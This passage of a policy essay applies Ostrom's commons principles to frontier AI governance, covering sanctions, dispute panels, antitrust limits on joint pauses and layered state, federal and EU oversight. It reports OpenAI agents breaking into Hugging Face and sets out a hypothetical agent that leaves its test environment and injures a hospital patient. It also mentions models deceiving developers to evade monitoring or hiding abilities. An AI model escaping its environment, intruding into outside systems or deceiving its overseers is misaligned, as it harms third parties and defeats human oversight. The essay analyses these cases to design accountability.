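| Breach | First time | If repeated or not put right |
|---|---|---|
| **A safety report or audit is late** | Private reminder with a new date | Notice to all members and a fine of 0.01 per cent of annual revenue |
| **A company fails to report a near miss** | Notice to all members, and a full written account | Public notice, a larger fine and an outside review of the company's incident logs |
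| **A company skips a promised test** | Public notice, and an outside evaluator runs the test at the company's expense | Much larger fine, and no vote on standards until the company passes an audit |
| **Agents break into outside systems** | The work stops until an outside evaluator approves the repairs, and the company compensates the victims | No vote on standards, and referral to the government |

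A fine of 0.01 per cent of annual revenue would cost a company with revenue of $20 billion $2 million, and a start-up with revenue of $100 million $10,000. Like the Spanish fines, it would depend on ability to pay. A company that promptly reported its own mistake could pay less.

If these rules had applied in May 2026 and had given companies a week to report unauthorised internet access, OpenAI would have had until early June to report what its team noticed. If it had missed that deadline and monitors had found out, the July failure would have counted as a second breach and brought in outside reviewers. If the reviewers could have started work within days, they might have found the message board before the agents reached Hugging Face.

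A voluntary body also has to collect its fines. Members could pay a deposit when they join, and the body could deduct fines from it. But unlike the players in the laboratory, a company can leave if a penalty would cost it more than membership is worth. The heaviest penalties would therefore need support from outside the body, for example from customers who buy only from members or from a government that can punish a company after it leaves.

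Before imposing any penalty, the body would have to establish what happened, and even the basic facts of the Hugging Face incident are in dispute. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI says it was already investigating exposed credentials and made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about them. This difference should affect the size of the penalty, because a company that finds its own breach deserves more leniency than one that hears about it from the victim.

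## Settling disputes

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it broke a rule. Ostrom's sixth principle calls for quick, cheap and local ways to settle conflicts, both among users and between users and officials.

Even honest people can read the same rule differently. The canal-cleaning rule that Ostrom describes leaves open who counts as a worker, whether four hours count as a day's work, and whether clearing the stretch beside one's own field counts. Farmers can also forget the date or fall ill, and without an accepted way to make up the work, they may begin to see the rule as unfair.

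If nobody has the job of interpreting a rule, each person follows their own reading and has a reason to choose the least demanding one. Ostrom found it hard to imagine complex rules lasting without a way to settle disputes, though she didn't think having one guaranteed an institution's survival. In some of her cases, village leaders settled quarrels informally. Where water was very scarce, as in eastern Spain, farmers relied on courts.

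### The water court of Valencia

The best known of these courts meets every Thursday at noon outside Valencia's cathedral. It has eight judges, called syndics, one for each irrigation canal. According to the Water Tribunal of Valencia's *Operation*, a canal guard usually brings the case, though a farmer can too. Common complaints include taking water out of turn, flooding a neighbour's field and leaving a canal dirty.

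The accused speak for themselves, without lawyers or written documents. They can call witnesses or ask the court to inspect the site. The syndics ask questions, deliberate in front of both sides and give their verdict at once. Nobody can appeal. The canal's own ordinances set the penalty, and its syndic carries out the sentence.

But that syndic takes no part in judging the case. If the accused farms on the right bank of the river, syndics from the left bank propose the sentence, and vice versa. The court can also try canal employees and even syndics, so it covers disputes between users and officials.

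The Water Tribunal of Valencia's *Key features* says that the court deals with offences from the past week and can delay a case by at most 21 days. It suggests that this speed may be the main reason the court has lasted for centuries. The court charges no fees and the syndics work unpaid, but the accused must pay the travel costs of the guard or bailiff.

### Google and the Seoul commitments

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use its new model Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, but published nothing about its safety tests. According to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini said nine days later that there was no safety report yet because the release was "experimental". Google published a short report in mid-April and a fuller one on 28 April.

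Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google in late August of breaking its Seoul commitments. They signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 parliamentarians. They wanted Google to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

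The two sides could disagree because the Seoul text left three things unclear:

- **When to report.** The signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, but the text set no deadline. The critics expected a report at release.
- **What counts as a release.** Google treated an experimental version differently from a finished product, although anyone could use it.
- **How much to say about outside testers.** The signatories promised to explain what part outsiders played. Google's fuller report mentioned outside testers but did not name them. In August Google said that they included Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but that the institute had received the model only after its release.

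The commitment's wording supports Google on the deadline, but its purpose supports the critics, because a report that comes weeks late can't help anyone decide whether to use a model at launch. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, since a dangerous model can do the same damage whatever its developer calls it.

An adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Fortune (2025) that Google had made similar promises to the White House in 2023 and under a G7 code of conduct in 2024. None of these agreements appointed anyone to decide whether Google had kept its word. The AI Security Institute could have confirmed when it received the model, but it had no authority to interpret the commitments. The lawmakers' letter did not settle the dispute, and it came 157 days after the release, more than seven times the longest delay that Valencia's court allows.

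### OpenAI and its own safety framework

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cyber attacks under its safety framework. OpenAI said this was a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework called for. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. A California law had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January, so OpenAI risked millions of dollars in fines, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

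OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had taken other precautions, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

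Part of this dispute is about the framework's wording. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in it. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The other part of the dispute is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if it did not. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

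OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI explained the rule in the report that accompanied the release, when it stood to gain from a lenient reading, and a syndic in Valencia with such a conflict of interest would have had to step aside.

California's attorney general could have investigated and asked a court to rule. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and there is no public record of a ruling. A similar argument began in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level.

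More disputes of this kind are likely. Google's framework, for example, promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". Model Republic notes that after Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026, the mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. People could reasonably disagree about whether a higher score on one benchmark is a new capability.

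### The missing arbiter

None of the main joint efforts provides an arbiter for such disputes. The Frontier Model Forum's three mandates do not include ruling on whether members have kept their promises. Its members could settle disagreements informally, as leaders did in some of Ostrom's villages, but the people they made those promises to might never learn the outcome.

The White House accord, which Trump compared to a constitution, has no equivalent of the courts that interpret constitutions in many countries. If an auditor and a company disagree about whether a control works "as intended", the auditor can report the disagreement to a committee of the company's own board. Trump suggested an oversight committee, which might one day hear such disputes, but he did not mention this role.

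SAFA could prevent some disputes, because its planned work includes spelling out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. A fixed deadline for safety reports would have prevented much of the argument over Gemini. But rule-writers can't foresee every case. Li mentions no arbiter among SAFA's planned functions, even though the founders based SAFA on FINRA, which runs an arbitration service for the securities industry.

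Some proposals would put independent examiners inside AI companies, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* calls them "the referee". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's November proposals also include independent monitors in the labs. Examiners can find out what happened, but someone else has to decide when a company disputes their findings. If METR objects to one of Anthropic's redactions, for example, there is no third party to settle the dispute.

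### Courts and the press as substitutes

| | Cost of complaining | Speed | Technical skill | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Valencia's water court** | No court fees | 21 days' delay at most | Judges know the canals | Witnesses and site visits |
| **The press** | Very low | Days | Borrowed from outside experts | Whatever companies or sources reveal |
| **Ordinary courts** | High | Months or years | Borrowed from expert witnesses | Can order a company to hand over documents |

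The press works fast. Nolan's article on the Midas Project's complaint appeared five days after OpenAI released the model. Fortune changed the headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim. That was fair to OpenAI, but readers still had two opposing accounts and no ruling. Reporters also can't force a company to answer. In April 2025 Fortune asked Google whether government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. In August it told TIME that the British institute had.

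Courts can demand answers, but they decide whether someone broke a law, which may not be the same as whether a company kept a promise. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. The Florida Attorney General relied on consumer-protection law, so the case is unlikely to settle what OpenAI's safety framework requires. The class action over Hugging Face is about unauthorised access to computers.

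California's law makes courts more useful, because it turns a company's own framework into a legal duty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. Under the law, a judge could rule on OpenAI's framework, but probably long after the model's release. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so a court would have much less reason to hear the dispute over Gemini.

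### What a standing panel would need

An industry body such as SAFA could set up a permanent panel to rule on what companies' safety promises mean. Valencia's court is a useful model for its speed and its rule against judging one's own side. But AI companies are rivals, so a panel of their executives would work badly. A competitor might favour a strict reading to delay another company's model, or a lenient one because it expected to need the same excuse. Google and Amazon also both own stakes in Anthropic, which adds to the problem. Most members should therefore come from outside the industry, and the panel would need both lawyers and people who can judge a safety test.

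**Access to confidential evidence** matters most when the dispute is about what a model can do. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a panel would have needed the full results of OpenAI's autonomy tests and the reasoning of its internal experts. Some of that material could help rivals or attackers, so panel members could read it under a duty of confidentiality and publish their ruling with narrow redactions. If a company withheld evidence, the panel could assume it was unfavourable to the company, as courts sometimes do.

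**Anyone with a serious case should be able to complain to the panel.** Campaigners and lawmakers led the two disputes, so if only member companies could complain, the panel might have heard neither. One panel member could quickly dismiss weak complaints to keep the workload down.

**Speed** would depend on companies asking questions early. Before releasing a model, a company could ask whether a particular safeguard applied, much as American taxpayers can ask the tax authority how it will treat a planned transaction. If OpenAI had asked its question three weeks before release, a panel with a 21-day limit could have answered in time. If a complaint came after release, the panel could order temporary precautions within days and give its full ruling later.

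The panel would also need a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. Suppose that safeguards would cost a company $2 million, and that leaving them out when the model needs them would cause $50 million of harm on average. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worthwhile when the chance that the model needs them is above 4 per cent. OpenAI's lack of a definitive test for autonomy would then be a reason to apply the safeguards.

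The panel could interpret ambiguous wording in a safety framework against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. Under this rule, OpenAI would have gained nothing by calling its own text ambiguous. Companies might respond by promising less, but common minimum rules would limit this because a company could not escape them by weakening its own framework.

A ruling also needs consequences. When companies join, they could agree to accept the panel's decisions, which the body could then enforce with its penalties. That agreement would not bind outsiders, but Valencia's court has a partial solution. It can convict someone from outside the irrigation communities who damages the canals, even if that person never appears, and the victim can then use the conviction as evidence in an ordinary civil court.

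## Freedom to organise and competition law

Ostrom's seventh principle requires that outside governments do not challenge users' right to make their own rules. Spanish law, for example, recognises Valencia's water court, so the court's verdicts have legal force. In Cox and colleagues' review, communities without this freedom were much less likely to succeed.

The main obstacle to rival companies organising themselves is competition law (antitrust law in the US). It forbids competitors to agree not to compete, and an agreement to hold back a dangerous product can look much like an agreement to restrict supply at customers' expense. Fishers met the same obstacle in 1956, when a US appeals court upheld the price-fixing conviction of an association of Gulf Coast shrimpers and oystermen. Some economists later argued that such fishers' unions had also protected the shrimp from overfishing.

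### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts look at three things, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*:

1. **Whether the companies agreed.** A company that pauses on its own does not break section 1, even if its rivals then decide to pause too.
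2. **What kind of agreement it was.** Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output *per se*, which means that they don't listen to any justification. Such agreements almost always harm customers.
3. **What effects it had.** Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the good an agreement does for competition against the harm.

An agreement to delay a model carries the most legal risk, because it limits what the companies supply and a court could condemn it at the second step. Companies that share a safety finding or agree on a test can each still decide what to sell and when, so a court would probably go on to the third step. Felstead thinks most such cooperation would survive it.

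Safety is a weak defence even there. An engineering society once banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

AI companies could still argue that customers want safer models, since courts recognise a better product as a benefit. They would have more trouble defending a restraint that mainly protected people who never buy the product, such as residents of a city that loses power in a cyber attack. Self-regulation already tends to neglect these people. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient in such a case because the possible harm is catastrophic, but no company can count on that.

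The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce US antitrust laws. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers who win get three times their losses. Suppose four companies have 10 million subscribers between them, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made each subscription worth $2 a month less for six months. The subscribers would have lost $120 million, and the companies would owe them $360 million.

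The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of its main treaty, which bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It has a written exception for agreements that bring technical or economic progress, if the companies also show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and real competition remains. In a 2021 article, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals for cooperation between AI developers under EU competition law and suggested designs that would reduce the conflict with it.

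One European case shows where technical cooperation becomes illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would run a similar risk if they agreed on a safety test and also agreed that none would do more than pass it.

### Four joint measures, from safest to riskiest

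**Sharing a vulnerability** carries the least risk. If OpenAI tells Google about a way of wording requests that defeats both companies' safeguards, neither gives up any freedom to compete. The risk rises if the message also reveals a release date or a price. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about threats to computer systems, but it would probably not cover a warning that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections were holding up the Act's long-term renewal.

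Fear of competition law can deter companies from cooperating even where the law allows it. The legal journal Just Security blames this fear for the lack of a joint response to adversarial distillation, in which outsiders ask a model huge numbers of questions to copy its abilities. Companies can ask the Department of Justice or the FTC for an opinion on a plan, but the answer often takes months.

**Agreeing on a test standard** is also fairly safe. Congress has passed a statute requiring courts to judge standards bodies by the rule of reason. A body that notifies the authorities of its work can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $120 million in the earlier example. But the statute covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, decisions by consensus and a way to appeal. SAFA might not qualify if its three founders kept control of the standards. The protection doesn't cover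 the participating companies, so they would still need to be careful about what they discussed.

**Refusing to deal with an uncertified rival** is much riskier. In a 1961 Supreme Court case, a maker of gas burners alleged that a trade association had denied its burner a seal of approval after unfair tests in which its competitors had a say, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Court held that this would be illegal. Later rulings have been more flexible, but courts still tend to condemn a boycott outright if the group controls something its rivals need.

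Computing power fits that description. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent it to many other developers, and most of them depend on Nvidia's chips. Each company can normally choose its own customers, so Microsoft could decide by itself to rent computers only to certified developers. If the cloud companies agreed to do this, an uncertified developer would have a strong case against them. Similarly, customers can each choose to buy only from a body's members, but the members should not organise this.

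**Jointly slowing development** is the riskiest. The most detailed proposal is *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The proposal comes in four versions, and Felstead assesses the risk of each under US law:

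| Who decides on the pause | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Each company, under public pressure** | Low | There is no agreement |
| **The companies, through a contract** | High | They promise one another to limit output |
| **An auditor with a separate contract with each company** | Fairly high, but easier to defend | One company's failed test still stops its rivals' work |
| **The government, through a law** | None | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

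A company that pauses alone does not risk a competition lawsuit, but it has little reason to expect others to follow. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for breaking the promise) are also evidence of an illegal agreement. These features closely match the monitoring and sanctions in Ostrom's principles. A vague promise to be careful is easy to defend in court because it is not binding.

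### The call for a slowdown

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September Dario Amodei went further in an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, he wanted the government to help mediate and thought certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

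Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the essay. Two days after it appeared, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he compared this work to cooperation between airlines. Lehane is probably right about sharing safety findings and setting standards, but the comparison is weaker for agreements to delay new models, because airlines don't usually agree to delay one another's new routes.

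The administration was hostile. Trump called fears that AI could threaten human existence "a hoax". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order to stop. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. Stan reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns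 are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as an acceptance, and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk.

The consumers will have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that they supported the same idea in public. Lehane confirmed joint work on safety, but safety standards do not necessarily slow anyone down. Still, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to say less about their plans, even though rivals need clear public promises to trust one another.

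### The exemption before Congress

Some members of Congress were already working on an exemption before Amodei's essay. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, proposed one that covered joint delays as well as shared information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce defined dangers. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these.

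The companies would have to describe the danger and the planned restriction to the Attorney General and the FTC in writing beforehand. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The two agencies could ask a court to stop an arrangement that unreasonably harmed competition.

The draft sets no maximum length for a delay, and the companies would not need permission to start one. Its explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies to shared information but not to joint delays. The notices would also be secret, so a start-up harmed by a delay might never learn why it happened.

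Latta then joined Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representative George Whitesides in introducing a similar bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, on 23 July. Schiff's office (2026) presents it mainly as a way to share information about threats such as the theft of American models, but PolicyRisk's summary of the bill shows that it would also allow limited joint delays.

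*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But in mid-September Claims Journal said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing by the end of the year, and Congress had not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, in November opposed an exemption. Many would welcome official guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Officials can revise guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law, which suits a fast-changing industry. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into what should replace them.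 But guidance does not stop customers or states from suing, so it would help much more with a testing standard than with a pause.

### What official backing is worth

The White House has been more receptive to common standards than to a slowdown. After objections from Zuckerberg and Huang stalled its draft executive order for a joint regulator, it told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. Trump then signed the accord, weeks after threatening companies that tried to slow development. Companies therefore have considerable freedom to organise audits but very little to organise a pause.

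This support makes a federal case against joint standards unlikely while Trump is president, but it doesn't change the law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies had no immunity even if government officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. A later administration could take a different view of SAFA, and consumers could sue at any time.

FINRA, the model for SAFA, is better protected from antitrust law because it works under a securities statute and a federal agency approves its rules. The stalled order could not have given an AI regulator the same protection, since only Congress can create an exemption. But the order could have put officials in charge of the process, making it harder for the companies to use the standards against competitors.

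The president already has a stronger tool, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Attorney General must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition could not achieve the same purpose. The Act might cover a short joint delay while engineers repaired critical software, but only if the administration wanted one.

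### Safety rules that shut out rivals

Ferguson suspects that the leading AI companies want rules that protect them from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that others in the administration share this view. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for cheap generics. It particularly objects to restrictions on open models, which compete with Anthropic's paid ones.

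Companies have used safety rules in this way before. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and to vote against plastic, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later ruled that they could be liable under antitrust law. Some people sincerely worried that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, so it was hard to separate the safety argument from the commercial one.

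According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that AI rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This exemption would protect many start-ups, but not an open-weight developer that was catching up with Anthropic. Critics have interests too. Meta would have come under the regulator that Zuckerberg opposed, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that a slowdown would affect.

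Because motives are hard to prove, a rule's effects are more useful to examine. Testing whether a model will help with biological weapons reduces a real danger, whoever built the model. Letting only companies with a large safety department release models would keep out small developers, including those whose models are harmless.

Several safeguards would make it harder to abuse the rules:

- **Open certification.** Any developer can take the test, whether or not it belongs to the body, and pays a fee it can afford.
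- **Limits on votes.** No company or group of allies can outvote everyone else, as the steel makers did.
- **Reasons and appeals.** A developer that fails learns why and can appeal to people who don't work for its competitors.
- **Short, specific pauses.** Felstead suggests allowing joint pauses only for narrowly defined dangers, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

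Publishing a short version of each notice to the government would add to these. The published version could name the companies, the general danger and the end date without explaining how to exploit the danger. A start-up could then object while the pause was still in force, and customers would know when to expect the delayed models.

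## Layers of governance above the companies

Ostrom's eighth principle, nested governance, applies where a resource is part of a larger system. Users then organise their rules, monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement in several connected layers. On one river in the northern Philippines, for example, nine irrigation associations each ran their own canals. Floods could destroy the river's dam several times a year, and rebuilding it took more labour than any one association had, so a federation of all nine did the work.

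Nested governance is one form of polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision-making act independently but take account of one another. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues applied the idea to American cities in 1961. Elinor Ostrom's team later compared police departments and found that the best size depended on the task. Small departments patrolled the streets at least as well as large ones, but it made sense for several departments to share a crime laboratory.

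In a nested system, each layer does something the one below cannot, and information passes between them. Two agencies that test the same model for the same danger overlap, but they are not necessarily nested. They may catch each other's mistakes, or each may test less carefully because it assumes the other was thorough.

### The layers in December 2026

| Layer | What exists | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
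| **Company** | Safety frameworks and internal controls | Direct sight of training and internal use |
| **Joint bodies** | Frontier Model Forum, White House accord, planned SAFA | Warnings between rivals and, if SAFA starts, common tests |
| **US states** | California's law, and New York's from January 2027 | Fines |
| **US federal government** | A testing centre, a task force and an executive order | Tests that use classified information |
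| **European Union** | AI Act and code of practice | Power to restrict a model in 27 countries |
| **International** | Summits, talks and a network of government testing institutes | A place to agree on rules for rival countries' developers, though no binding ones yet |

The European Union stands beside the American layers, so a problem that Washington can't solve doesn't automatically pass to Brussels.

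### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

The EU's AI Act and California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) already put binding duties on frontier developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which closely follows SB 53, will do the same from 1 January 2027. The governor signed RAISE in December 2025 and a renegotiated version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

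| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The same, with more detail | Test the most powerful models, reduce their risks and protect them from theft |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code says 2 to 15 days |
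| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Like California's law, New York's requires a framework only from companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a computing threshold.

The most important words in both laws are "comply with", because they make a company's voluntary promises legally binding. California's attorney general can now sue a company that skips a test it promised in its framework, or that makes a materially false statement about complying with that framework.

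SB 53 also settles much of the argument over Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it gives outsiders access to a new model. The only exception is for access meant mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that an "experimental" release qualifies, but that would be hard to defend when anyone can use the model for free.

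A company can still rewrite its promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a company to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague. They must describe how they "approach" outside testing, for example, and a company could satisfy this by writing that it uses outside testers when it sees fit. New York tries to prevent such answers by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject.

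The fines are small for the largest companies. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. Small fines suit Ostrom's account of a first breach, and New York's higher limit of $3 million for later violations is a simple graduated sanction. But a company can gain much more than $3 million by releasing a model early.

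SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

The European code of practice explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Like the state laws, the safety and security chapter relies on safety frameworks that companies write themselves, but the Commission can examine whether a framework is good enough.

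### Testing and oversight in Washington

Federal agencies know things about cyber attacks that states and companies don't, but they have no comparable law to enforce. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up classified tests of models' cyber attack capabilities and the voluntary 30-day government review before release. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing system for models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

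Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies' money. This review would take time, but it would separate two jobs that AI companies also combine when they write and apply their own thresholds.

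The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Closer control might solve the coordination problems that a White House official mentioned, but states and companies have less reason to trust a test result if they suspect political influence, and they can't check results that the centre doesn't publish.

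The administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on the accord's deadlines with the six signatories. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of the vice chairs Stan lists is Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. This might make the companies take the deadlines more seriously, but the task force has no legal power to enforce them.

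Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

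### An agent in a hospital network

A hypothetical incident shows how well the layers connect. In March 2027, an American company with $20 billion in revenue is using AI agents to improve its own software. The agents run on a model that the company also sells in New York and Europe. On a Monday, engineers discover that one agent has left its test environment and entered the computers of a hospital group with sites in the US and Ireland, though nobody is hurt.

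The company may not have to tell either state. Under both laws, losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The one near miss a company must report is a model deceiving it to get round its monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The company initially judges whether the agent did this.

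An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered more. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. As a result, the laws can miss the kind of early warning that OpenAI had before the break-in at Hugging Face.

On Wednesday the agent's activity makes the hospital's scheduling system fail, and a patient is injured when an operation starts late. The company now has several deadlines:

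| Who hears about it | Deadline | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Police or another suitable authority** | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Use ordinary emergency powers |
| **New York's new AI office** | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe that a critical incident has occurred | Review the report and pass it on; the state can sue over violations |
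| **The EU's AI Office** | Probably 5 days under the code, which treats serious cybersecurity breaches as urgent | Investigate; the Commission can order fixes or restrict the model in Europe |
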